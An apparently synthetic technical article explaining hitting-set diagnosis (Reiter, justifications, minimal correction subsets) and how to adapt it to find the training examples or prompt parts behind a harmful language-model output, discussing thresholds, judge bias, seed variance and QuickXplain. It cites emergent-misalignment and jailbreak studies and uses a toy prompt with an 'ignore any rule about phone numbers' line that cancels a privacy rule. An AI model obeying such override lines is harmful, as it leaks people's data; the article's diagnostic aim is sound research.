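# Finding the minimal training examples, rules or prompt parts behind a harmful model output: hitting-set diagnosis and its limits

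## Minimal axiom sets, conflicts and hitting sets

Hitting-set diagnosis, a method from logic and the study of faulty devices, traces a wrong result to the smallest groups of elements that produce it and finds the smallest removals that make the result disappear. Raymond Reiter gave the method its general form in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). People have since used it to diagnose robots, hardware designs, computer programs and spreadsheets, among other things (Rodler, *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics*, 2016).

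We can ask the same kind of question about a harmful output of a neural language model. The cause may be a few of its many training examples, one rule in its instructions, or two sentences in a long prompt that are harmless separately. An investigator wants to know which small set is enough to produce the output, and how little could be removed to stop it. For logical knowledge bases, both questions have exact answers, and each answer determines the other. The proof is short, but it relies on a few properties of logical entailment, and neural networks aren't guaranteed to have any of them.

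### A conclusion with two derivations

A knowledge base is a finite set of statements, called axioms, from which a program called a reasoner derives further statements. An ontology is a knowledge base whose axioms describe the classes of things in some field and the relations between those classes. A set of axioms S entails a conclusion c, written S ⊨ c, if c is true in every situation in which all the axioms in S are true. Errors accumulate as knowledge bases grow. Rodler mentions the medical ontology SNOMED CT, which has more than 395,000 terms, and points out that several editors often work on one ontology independently and that software generates parts of some ontologies. When a knowledge base entails something false, an editor needs to know which few axioms to examine.

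Four axioms are enough to show the problem:

- a1: A is a B
- a2: B is a D
- a3: A is a C
- a4: C is a D

The unwanted conclusion is that A is a D. For example, let A be whales, B animals that live in the sea, C animals with fins, and D fish. The knowledge base then entails that whales are fish in two ways, first because they live in the sea and second because they have fins.

Seven of the sixteen subsets of {a1, a2, a3, a4} entail the conclusion. Five of those contain at least one superfluous axiom. For instance, {a1, a2, a3} still entails the conclusion without a3. The other two, {a1, a2} and {a3, a4}, are minimal. Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, calls such a set a justification, which is a set J of axioms such that J ⊨ c and no proper subset of J entails c. "Minimal axiom set" is a plainer name for the same thing. Axiom pinpointing is the task of finding one justification or all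 of them. Peñaloza illustrates it with a toy language in which the axioms are arrows between points and a conclusion states that one point is reachable from another, so a justification is a path without detours. In this language, the four axioms form two paths from A to D. The definition is now used well outside its original field. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) takes the smallest justification of each conclusion as the correct answer when it tests whether language models can pick out the premises of an ontology proof.

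To get rid of the conclusion, an editor has to break both derivations. No single deletion does that. Four pairs do: {a1, a3}, {a1, a4}, {a2, a3} and {a2, a4}. Each pair is a minimal repair, a set whose deletion leaves axioms that no longer entail the conclusion, while deleting any smaller part of it would not be enough. (Some writers reserve the word "repair" for the axioms that stay behind.)

All four repairs remove the conclusion, but some are much better than others. Deleting {a2, a4} removes two false axioms, while deleting {a1, a3} removes two true axioms about whales and keeps the false claim that everything living in the sea is a fish. Entailment alone gives no reason to prefer one repair over another, so choosing between them requires other information. Rodler's method gets this information from a human expert, who answers questions about what the corrected knowledge base should entail.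 Each answer rules out some of the remaining repairs.

### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

Reiter started with devices, aiming to find the faulty part of a machine from its design and observed behaviour, without statistics on which parts usually fail. His theory defines a system as a pair, SD and COMPONENTS. SD, the system description, is a set of logical sentences about how the parts behave and connect, and COMPONENTS is a finite set of names for the parts. SD uses a special predicate, AB, for "abnormal". A typical sentence of SD is: if x is an and-gate and x is not abnormal, then the output of x is the logical "and" of its two inputs. An observation, OBS, is another finite set of sentences, such as those recording the device's inputs and outputs.

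Something is wrong when the observation contradicts the assumption that every part works, that is, when

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ COMPONENTS}

is inconsistent. Two definitions then organise the search for the fault.

A conflict set is a set C of components for which SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ C} is inconsistent. Given the observations, the components in C cannot all be working.

A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ COMPONENTS ∖ Δ} is consistent. Dropping the assumption that the members of Δ work removes the contradiction, and dropping it for any proper subset of Δ does not. Reiter's first definition also asserts AB(c) for every member of Δ, but a short proof shows that this makes no difference. Reiter calls the minimality requirement the principle of parsimony. Without it, the set of all components would count as a diagnosis in almost every case.

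The paper's worked example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has five gates: two exclusive-or gates X1 and X2, two and-gates N1 and N2, and an or-gate R. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, a working adder returns the sum digit 0 and the carry digit 1. The observed circuit returns 1 and 0, so both digits are wrong. The sum digit depends only on X1 and X2, so they cannot both be working, and {X1, X2} is a conflict set. The carry digit gives a second conflict set, {X1, N2, R}. If all three gates worked, X1 would output 1. N2 would combine this with the third input, also 1, and pass a 1 to R. R would then output 1 whatever N1 did, but the observed carry digit is 0. Reiter obtains three diagnoses from these two conflict sets: {X1}, {X2, N2} and {X2, R}. A fault in X1 alone would explain both wrong digits. If X1 is working, X2 must be faulty, and so must N2 or R.

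Ontology repair is a special case. In the whale example, each axiom ai becomes a component i, and SD contains, for each i, the sentence "if component i is not abnormal, then ai holds". OBS is the report of a whale that is not a fish. A set of components is then a conflict set exactly when the corresponding axioms entail that whales are fish. The minimal conflict sets are {a1, a2} and {a3, a4}, and the diagnoses are the four minimal repairs.

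### One pattern under several names

A third version of the same structure comes from propositional logic, where the units are clauses. A clause is a disjunction such as "not p, or q", and a set of clauses is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is an unsatisfiable set of clauses whose proper subsets are all satisfiable. A minimal correction subset is a set of clauses whose removal makes the remaining clauses satisfiable, while removing only a proper subset of it does not. Belov and Marques-Silva (2012), in *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic*, identify these two notions with Reiter's minimal conflict sets and diagnoses, respectively.

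In the whale example, the axioms for one particular animal become "not A, or B", "not B, or D", "not A, or C" and "not C, or D". Two more clauses record that the animal is a whale (A) and is not a fish (not D). The six clauses are jointly unsatisfiable. The choice of which clauses can be deleted matters for everything later. If all six can be, the list of minimal corrections grows from four to six, because deleting either the statement that the animal is a whale or the statement that it is not a fish also restores consistency. An editor who trusts those two statements can rule out these extra corrections by holding the statements fixed, so that they are included in every test but never proposed for deletion. Belov and Marques-Silva call such fixed clauses "group-0", and in ontology work they are the trusted axioms. The general term is background.

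| Field | Component | Background | Minimal harmful set | Minimal removal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device diagnosis | assumption that one part works | system description and observation | minimal conflict set | diagnosis |
| Ontologies | axiom | trusted axioms | justification | minimal set of deleted axioms |
| Propositional logic | clause | group-0 clauses | minimal unsatisfiable subset | minimal correction subset |

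The column headings are general names for what the three fields share. A component is any unit that can be kept or removed, and it can contain more than one statement. Peñaloza describes versions in which the units are whole groups of axioms, and Belov and Marques-Silva prove that the theory still holds when the groups overlap. A harm test takes a subset of the components, adds the background, and returns yes or no. A harmful set is one for which the test returns yes. A minimal harmful set is a harmful set with no harmful proper subset, and a removal set is a set whose removal from the whole makes the test return no. In logic, "harm" just means the unwanted conclusion or the contradiction.

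Published examples on different subjects can share the full adder's pattern of conflicts and diagnoses. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) uses four clauses: C1 is "p", C2 is "not p", C3 is "q", and C4 is "not p, or not q". The minimal unsatisfiable subsets are {C1, C2} and {C1, C3, C4}, and the minimal correction subsets are {C1}, {C2, C3} and {C2, C4}. These match the adder's conflicts and diagnoses, with C1 in the place of X1 and C2 in the place of X2. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) describes an alarm system for a room of refrigerated medicines, with one unit that compares two thermometers, one that averages them, and two alarms. The observation yields two minimal conflicts, of two and three parts, which overlap in the comparing unit. The three diagnoses follow the adder's pattern,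 and the comparing unit is the only part whose failure alone would explain the observation.

In each of these examples a single removal is enough, because the minimal harmful sets share a member. Reiter proved in general that a single component is a diagnosis exactly when it belongs to every minimal conflict set. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) uses the corresponding fact about ontologies as a shortcut, since any axiom common to all justifications is by itself a smallest possible repair. In the whale example, the two minimal axiom sets are disjoint, so every repair needs at least two deletions. The adder also shows that a minimal diagnosis need not be the smallest. {X2, R} is minimal, since neither gate alone is a diagnosis, but {X1} is smaller.

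*From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) computes the possible repairs to a database from minimal hitting sets in the same way. The components are rows of a table, and the harm is a violated constraint on the data.

In *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, Marques-Silva and Janota (2014) generalize the pattern to the task of finding a minimal subset of a finite set for which a monotone predicate holds. A predicate is monotone if, whenever it holds for a subset, it also holds for every subset that contains it. For example, "has at least K members" is monotone, but "has an odd number of members" is not, because adding one member to an odd set makes it even. They show that more than a dozen problems about logical formulas, including finding minimal unsatisfiable subsets and minimal correction subsets, are instances of this task.

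### The duality theorem

A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if none of its proper subsets is a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets for {a1, a2} and {a3, a4} contain one element from each pair, and they are the four repairs.

The duality theorem states that this always happens, and that it also happens the other way round. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2021), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, give both halves in one proposition, here in the general vocabulary:

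1. A set is a minimal removal set exactly when it is a minimal hitting set of the collection of all minimal harmful sets.
2. A set is a minimal harmful set exactly when it is a minimal hitting set of the collection of all minimal removal sets.

We can check the second half on the example. A set that hits {a1, a3}, {a1, a4}, {a2, a3} and {a2, a4} must contain both a1 and a2, or both a3 and a4. If it lacked one from each pair, say a1 and a3, it would miss the repair {a1, a3}. The minimal hitting sets of the repairs are therefore {a1, a2} and {a3, a4}, the same axiom sets that the repairs came from.

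Let U be the set of all components, and suppose that U is harmful and the background alone is not. The main claim in the first half of the proof is that a set R is a removal set if and only if it hits every minimal harmful set.

Suppose first that R misses some minimal harmful set M. Then U ∖ R contains M, so U ∖ R is also harmful. This is the step that uses monotonicity. R is therefore not a removal set. In the example, deleting a1 and a2 misses {a3, a4}, and the remaining axioms still entail that whales are fish.

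Now suppose R is not a removal set, so U ∖ R is harmful. Because U ∖ R is finite, it has a harmful subset M with no harmful proper subset. M is then a minimal harmful set, and R shares no element with M because M lies inside U ∖ R. This part of the argument assumes only that U ∖ R is finite.

The removal sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets, so the minimal removal sets are the minimal hitting sets, which proves the first half. The proof of the second half is similar. Suppose M is harmful but misses some removal set R. Then M lies inside U ∖ R, so U ∖ R is harmful by monotonicity, which contradicts R being a removal set. Conversely, suppose M hits every removal set. M does not hit U ∖ M, so U ∖ M is not a removal set, and removing it leaves a harmful set, which is M. The harmful sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every removal set. Hitting the minimal removal sets is enough,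 because every removal set contains a minimal one.

The odd-number predicate shows how the argument breaks when the marked step is not available. Take three components and call a subset harmful if its size is odd. The minimal harmful sets are the three single components, and the only set that hits them all is the whole. But removing any one component leaves two, an even number, so it stops the harm even though the hitting-set calculation never finds it. Removing a set that hits every minimal harmful set still stops the harm, because the second part of the proof did not use monotonicity. A later section repairs the theorem for logics and harm tests that are not monotone.

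The statement assumes that the background alone is harmless. If the trusted axioms entail the conclusion on their own, the empty set is already a minimal harmful set. No set can share an element with it, so removing other axioms cannot prevent the conclusion. *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) includes this condition in its definition of a justification, and Reiter states it as the requirement that SD ∪ OBS be consistent. For a fine-tuned model, with the pretrained model as background, the condition is that the pretrained model does not already show the harmful behaviour.

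The hitting set must also cover every justification. If an editor knows only of {a1, a2} and deletes a2, the ontology still entails that whales are fish, because another justification remains. The standard procedure in *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* therefore computes all the justifications, then deletes a minimal hitting set of them. Every minimal hitting set gives a minimal repair, and every minimal repair can be found this way. If the list of justifications is incomplete, deleting a hitting set may not remove the harm, so someone has to run the harm test on what remains.

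### What the proof asks of entailment

The whole construction works for any harm test with the right properties. Logical entailment has four of them that matter.

The theory requires that a set of axioms either entails a conclusion or does not. If entailment came in degrees, "harmful set" and "minimal" would have no fixed meaning. Reiter noted that the theory requires little else of a logic: each sentence must be true or false in a given structure, and "and", "or" and "not" must have their usual meanings. Probabilities are compatible with this if they are assigned to the axioms. Peñaloza describes systems that give each axiom a probability of being true and use the justifications to calculate the probability of the conclusion. In those systems, any definite set of axioms still either entails the conclusion or does not.

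*Monotonicity* means that adding an axiom never cancels a conclusion. The marked step in the proof relies on this property. Rodler also points out a practical consequence, which is that only deletion can remove an unwanted entailment. If an ontology entails that whales are fish, adding the axioms that whales are mammals and that no mammal is a fish leaves that conclusion in place and introduces a contradiction.

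Monotonicity also makes it easy to recognise a minimal set. Kabir and Meel define a minimal unsatisfiable subset as one that becomes satisfiable when any single clause is removed, whereas Gamba and colleagues require every proper subset to be satisfiable. The two definitions are equivalent for clauses, because every proper subset is contained in a set formed by removing just one clause, and any subset of a satisfiable set is satisfiable. Without monotonicity, the definitions can differ. A set may stop being harmful when any single member is removed, yet still contain a much smaller harmful set that can be found only by removing several members at once. A set that passes only the single-member check is called 1-minimal.

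Reiter also describes diagnosis as a form of nonmonotonic reasoning, in the sense that a new measurement may overturn every existing diagnosis of a device. In one of the paper's examples, a single reading replaces all four diagnoses with four larger ones. The underlying entailment relation is still monotone, so a new reading can add conflict sets but never remove one. Rodler also requires that every formula entails itself and that adding a consequence to the knowledge base explicitly yields no new conclusions. These two properties are used to handle lists of conclusions that the corrected knowledge base must have, but the duality theorem doesn't need them.

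*Independence from order and from the reasoner.* Entailment relates a set to a conclusion, and a set has no order, so it makes no difference where a1 appears in the file. The choice of reasoner doesn't matter either, as long as it is correct, which is why Rodler treats it as a black box. The order of the search does affect which minimal set turns up first. A program that tries to delete the four axioms one at a time ends with {a3, a4} if it starts with a1, and with {a1, a2} if it starts with a3. But the full collection of minimal sets is the same in either case. Reiter ran the adder example with two imaginary theorem provers, one of which began by returning a needlessly large conflict set. One search took five calls to the prover and the other took six, and both found the same three diagnoses.

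*Fast repeated tests.* The theorem holds however long the tests take, but their speed matters in any use of it. Peñaloza's basic procedure for finding a single justification needs only one entailment test per axiom. Finding all justifications can take far more, because their number can grow exponentially. Suppose that A leads to D through any of twenty intermediate classes instead of two, with two axioms for each. These forty axioms have twenty minimal axiom sets and 2²⁰ minimal repairs, more than a million. If twenty copies of the four-axiom example are instead joined end to end, so that the D of one is the A of the next, the eighty axioms have more than a million minimal sets for the overall conclusion but only eighty minimal repairs, since it is enough to cut both branches of any one copy. Either list can therefore be much longer than the other. Large numbers also occur in practice. Rodler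 reports a real knowledge base of 1,300 formulas with 1,782 minimal diagnoses.

Logicians can tolerate this because each test is usually fast. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, notes that current satisfiability solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. Peñaloza reports that one program has computed all the justifications for each of SNOMED's 5,415,670 elementary conclusions. For some description logics, however, the worst-case time for a single entailment test is doubly exponential in the size of the input. Even then, logicians can remove an axiom and test what still follows without rebuilding the reasoner. The literal equivalent for a training example is to retrain the model without it.

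## Turning a harmful output into a yes-or-no test on subsets

In logic, an automated reasoner can serve as the yes-or-no test. For a neural model, the investigator has to build the test by deciding what counts as the harm, which units (training examples, rules or prompt parts) the search may remove, and how to remove them. Each decision can change which minimal sets the search finds.

### One output or a rate of outputs

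The simplest test uses a single output. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the fewest training examples whose removal would reverse a given decision by a binary text classifier. Such a classifier compares a probability with a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, so every decision is already a yes or a no. In one case the classifier had called a favourable film review negative, and their method traced the mistake to a single superficially similar training review.

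A chat model usually draws its answers at random, so the same question can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. Investigators therefore tend to measure how often the answers are harmful. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on narrowly harmful examples. They fine-tuned an open model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions. A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 9 for agreement with human values. About 45% of the 440 answers scored below 3, the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned.

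A single rate can combine different harms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways. If one subset of the data makes a model deceptive, another makes it give dangerous medical advice, and both produce a 30% rate, a test on the overall rate treats both subsets as causes of the same harm. Testing each behaviour separately avoids this but leaves fewer answers for each test.

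### Components and background

The division into components and background carries over from logic, though the cost of a test rises steeply.

| Search over | Component | Background | Way to remove a component | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology | axiom | trusted axioms | leave it out of the input | one call to the reasoner |
| Prompt | sentence or rule | the model and the rest of the prompt | delete the text | a set of sampled answers |
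| Fine-tuning data | example or cluster | pretrained model, trusted data, training settings | fine-tune again without it | at least one fine-tuning run, plus answers |
| Pretraining data | whole source | training settings and later fine-tuning | pretrain again without it | at least one pretraining run, plus all later steps |

Single training examples give the most precise diagnosis, but they make poor components when the data contain near-copies. Suppose the harm needs one example from each of five groups, and each group holds ten near-copies of the same bad advice. Then there are 100,000 minimal harmful sets with essentially the same content, and removing any one example does not prevent the harm. Near-copies also distort methods that score examples one at a time. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that adding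 up individual scores counts the same contribution several times. Treating each group as a single component leaves only one minimal set. However, a group may include examples that don't contribute to the harm, and the search cannot distinguish them from those that do.

Whole data sources are coarser still, but results about them are more likely to repeat. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks the contributions of broad domains of text through several pretraining runs. The pattern stayed much the same when the initial weights or data order changed, except in one anomalous run.

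In a prompt, sentences and rules are the natural units, but some depend on each other. An exception makes no sense without the rule it modifies, so it is safer to treat the two as one component.

### What removal leaves uncontrolled

Deleting text from a prompt takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged. But it also shifts the remaining text and may garble it, so a "no" could result from the damage to the prompt instead of the missing content. One way to check is to replace the deleted text with neutral text of the same length.

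Retraining on a subset changes the number of updates to the network as well as the data. Paulo and colleagues trained in batches of 16 and went through the data once, so 5,900 examples gave about 369 updates. One per cent of the data is 59 examples, enough for only four updates. Their set-up increases the size of the updates over the first ten steps, so such a run would end before they reached full size. Training on 1% of the data produced little misalignment. But when Paulo and colleagues repeated the most influential 1% until the number of updates matched the full run, most of the misalignment came back. With a threshold of 25%, for example, the same 59 examples would probably count as harmless without repetition and harmful with it. Matching the number of updates is not neutral either, because it means showing each example about a hundred times.

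Removing an example also moves later examples into different batches. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a set-up that avoids both problems by giving each example a weight. To remove an example, its weight is set to zero while it keeps its place in its batch, so the number of updates and the order of the other examples stay fixed.

Estimating the result of retraining, without doing it, takes the least compute. An influence score estimates how much one training example changes a chosen output. To predict the effect of removing a group, most methods add the scores of its members, which, as Tailor and colleagues note, ignores interactions between examples. This omission is serious here because a minimal harmful set may consist of examples that have no effect separately. Even for simple classifiers, where influence estimates work well, the estimates need checking. When Yang and colleagues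 tested their search on classifying sentiment in tweets, it returned a set for 90% of the test items, but the decision flipped after retraining for only 68%.

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method is much more accurate. It calculates how the final result depends on each example's weight throughout training. For a language model with two billion parameters, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true results of removing random 1% subsets of the training data. However, a search for a small harmful set removes nearly all the data, and the predictions may not be accurate there. Estimates are therefore best used to propose candidates, which retraining can then confirm or reject.

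### The test and its two questions

Let U be the set of all components and S any subset of it. Combine S with the background, collect answers, and let p(S) be the measured share of harmful ones. For a threshold t, the harm test is

h(S) = 1 if p(S) ≥ t, and h(S) = 0 if p(S) < t.

An investigator can use h to look for small sets S that are enough to produce the harm, where h(S) = 1, or small sets R whose removal stops it, where h(U ∖ R) = 0. The first search ends up testing very small sets, and the second tests nearly complete ones. The sets they find can differ greatly in size. If any 300 of 6,000 examples were enough to produce the harm, stopping it would require removing more than 5,700.

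The duality theorem requires a monotone test, and h may not be monotone. It also requires the same threshold for both questions. If "suffices" means a rate of at least 40% and "stops" means a rate below 5%, a subset with a rate of 20% is neither harmful nor harmless, so the theorem does not apply.

### Choosing the threshold

The diagnosis depends partly on the threshold t. If removing a group of examples lowers the rate from 45% to 40%, the group is a removal set for t = 42% but not for t = 30%.

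The threshold t should be higher than both the rate that the background produces alone and the rate that harmless training produces. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a model on statements of unpopular but innocuous aesthetic preferences, and the judge still classed 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. With a threshold of 5%, those preferences would count as a harmful set. t should also be far enough below the rate for the full set that chance cannot easily reverse the verdict on U.

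The test's result also depends on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. A test with t = 10% could therefore give either result on the same answers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cut-off for a misaligned answer from 50 to 90 changed the rates, but the pattern of change from before to after fine-tuning remained. A change in scoring can flip the result of a fixed-threshold test even when such a before-and-after comparison holds, so an investigator should settle the judge, the cut-off and t before the search begins.

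### Sampling error

Even with all of this settled, p(S) varies from one sample of answers to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p based on n independent answers as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 45% and 440 answers, this is √(0.45 × 0.55/440), or about 2.4 percentage points. If the threshold t is 40%, the measured rate falls below it about 2% of the time, giving a false "no". If t is 43%, that happens about 20% of the time.

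The formula treats the 440 answers as independent, but they come from only 44 questions. If all ten answers to a question were always alike, there would be only 44 independent observations, and the standard error would be 7.5 points. Miller found that accounting for similarity among answers in the same group tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage.

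Whether to make this correction depends on which questions the diagnosis is meant to cover. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between the noise that comes from sampling answers and the noise that comes from choosing the questions. If the harm is defined as misbehaviour on these 44 questions, only the answers vary, and the standard error is at most 2.4 points. The larger figure applies if the diagnosis is meant to hold for similar questions too.

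Even a low error rate per test can make a long search unreliable. The basic search for a single minimal set runs one test per component, so 100 components take 100 tests. If each verdict has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A false "no" makes the search keep a component it could have dropped, so the final set is still harmful but not minimal. A false "yes" makes it discard a component the harm needs, so the final set may be harmless.

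A majority vote of three independent tests cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 2% to about 0.12% and raises the chance of an error-free search to about 89%. If the third test runs only when the first two disagree, the whole search takes about 204 tests instead of 100.

Another remedy is a third verdict, "unresolved", for rates within two standard errors of the threshold. The investigator then collects more answers. This can take many answers, because halving the standard error requires four times as many. With t = 30%, a subset whose true rate is 33% needs about 1,000 answers for an even chance of a verdict, and one at 31% needs about 8,600. Checking the result after every batch also makes a false verdict more likely, so repeated checks require a wider margin.

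Some subsets will still be unresolved when the budget runs out. In a search for a harmful set, the cautious choice is to treat them as harmless and keep the component being tested. In a search for a removal set, the cautious choice is to treat them as still harmful and remove more components. The two searches then use different tests, so the sets found by one may not be hitting sets for those found by the other.

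More answers do not correct a biased judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the effect. Suppose the judge catches a fraction a of harmful answers and correctly passes a fraction b of harmless ones. If the true rate is θ, the expected measured rate is

(a + b − 1)θ + (1 − b).

For a = 0.9 and b = 0.95, a true rate of 2% appears as about 7%, however many answers the judge reads. An investigator can estimate a and b from a sample of answers labelled by people, then solve for θ. If a and b are the same for every subset, the bias only shifts the effective threshold. But each retrained model writes differently, and the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one correction for several models needs justification, and that even modest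 remaining bias can produce a false verdict when two rates are close.

### Retraining with another seed

Retraining adds variation that has no counterpart in logic. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and in training it typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Holding only one of these constant removes little of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the final loss (the model's average prediction error) of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Some variation can remain even when every random choice is fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports training an image generator 24 times this way. The final weights still typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, because processors working in parallel add numbers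 in varying orders and the rounding errors grow.

Different weights matter only if the networks behave differently, and on familiar kinds of data they often behave alike. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds that initial weights and data order had no effect on accuracy for such data, but large effects for data unlike the training set. Emergent misalignment also appears outside the subject of the training data, so there is reason to expect it to vary between runs.

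Direct measurements of harmfulness do show such variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models on the same data five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. With t = 78%, the same dataset would be classed as harmful or harmless depending on the seed. The usual error bars don't include this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns accuracy, not harm, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 test items.

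The largest of these experiments compared 150 small models to separate the effects of data and chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each dataset and two separate runs of the same safety training on each pretrained model. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, though the interval for this estimate is wide (12% to 70%). The pretraining run accounted for 32%, and the order of examples in safety training for 19%. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the wrong order 23% of the time.

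The dataset had even less effect on which prompts a model failed on. Failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.81 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.78 between runs on different data. If the observation is a failure on one prompt, a verdict that the pretraining data caused it may hold only for one run. Verdicts on fine-tuning data are more reliable, at least for small models like these, if they are limited to one particular pretrained model.

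A verdict is a property of the data only if it takes into account the whole range of networks that the data could produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each retraining as a random draw from a distribution that the dataset determines. The test must then summarise that distribution, and different summaries can lead to different verdicts. Suppose one subset gives a harm rate of 30% in every run, while another gives 90% in a third of runs and zero in the rest. Both average 30%, but a developer who trains only once faces very different risks. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show that training examples have no single correct ranking by influence until someone decides how to weigh rare large effects against small certain ones. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* also reports examples whose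 removal changed the spread of results considerably but barely moved the average, so a test based on the average would miss them.

Alternatively, the test can concern a single training run. If the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the other random choices are fixed, the trained network depends only on the data, apart from hardware effects. Ilyas and Engstrom recommend this approach when the question is about a specific model. The answer explains why that model misbehaves, but retraining on the repaired data with different random choices could still produce the harmful output.

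Averaging over runs multiplies the computation each test needs. Paulo and colleagues retrained twelve times for each filtered dataset they tested. At that rate, a search of 100 tests needs 1,200 fine-tuning runs and 528,000 judged answers. For pretraining data, even one run per test is usually impractical. Chang and colleagues cite a set of seven-billion-parameter models that each took about 15,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips, so 100 tests would take 1.5 million hours. A search over the parts of a prompt needs no retraining, because only the prompt changes between tests.

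## Shrinking a prompt to the parts that produce the output

Testing part of a prompt takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. If the model always picks its most probable next word, the same prompt nearly always gives the same answer, so each test needs only one model call. Three standard procedures use such tests to shrink a harmful prompt to a smaller set of parts that is still harmful. They differ in how many tests they need and in what they guarantee when the harm test is not monotone.

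### Deleting one component at a time

The simplest procedure goes through the components once, removing each in turn and running the harm test on what remains. If the output is still harmful, the component stays out for good; otherwise it goes back in. A prompt of n components takes n tests, however many components are left at the end.

If the test is monotone, meaning that every subset of a harmless set is harmless, the result is a minimal harmful set. Suppose the procedure kept component c because the set S that remained at that point was harmless without c. The final set M is a subset of S, so M without c is a subset of S without c, and is therefore also harmless.

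Three sentences are enough to show how this fails when the test is not monotone:

- a: Ignore any rule about phone numbers.
- b: Never reveal a phone number.
- c: End every answer with the customer's phone number.

Suppose that b blocks c and a cancels b, so the whole prompt is harmful. The procedure first removes a, but b then blocks the phone number, so it puts a back. It next removes b, and the number still appears, so b stays out. Finally, it removes c, but nothing else calls for a number, so it puts c back. The procedure ends with {a, c}, although c alone is enough. Sentence a mattered only while b was present, but a single pass never tests a again after removing b, so the result is not even 1-minimal.

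Repeating the pass until it removes nothing gives a 1-minimal set. Every pass except the last removes at least one component, so n components require at most n(n + 1)/2 tests, or about 500,000 for 1,000 components. If the test is monotone, the second pass removes nothing and takes only one test per surviving component.

### QuickXplain

Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain, published in 2004, removes components in blocks. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, gives the first published proof that it works, and describes it for any monotone yes-or-no test. After checking that the whole prompt is harmful, it proceeds as follows:

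1. Split the components into a first half and a second half.
2. Test the first half together with the background. If it is harmful, drop the whole second half.
3. If it is harmless, search the second half in the same way, treating the first half as background for the time being.
4. Search the first half, with the survivors of the second half as background. If those survivors are already harmful without the first half, drop all of it.

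Once the search narrows a necessary block to one component, it keeps that component without another test. The table shows the search on an eight-sentence prompt in which sentences 3 and 7 together produce the harmful output.

| Test | Sentences in the prompt | Harmful? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | no | 5–8 contains a necessary sentence |
| 2 | 1–6 | no | 7–8 contains a necessary sentence |
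| 3 | 1–7 | yes | drop 8, keep 7 |
| 4 | 1–4 and 7 | yes | drop 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 7 | no | 1–4 contains a necessary sentence |
| 6 | 1, 2 and 7 | no | 3–4 contains a necessary sentence |
| 7 | 1–3 and 7 | yes | drop 4, keep 3 |
| 8 | 3 and 7 | yes | drop 1 and 2 |

Deletion would also need eight tests here. QuickXplain saves tests when a long prompt contains only a few necessary components. For n components and a final set of k, *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) gives the worst case as

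2k · log₂(n/k) + 2k

tests. With 1,000 components and 8 responsible, this comes to 16 × 6.97 + 16, or about 127 tests, against 1,000 for deletion. The best case is about 23.

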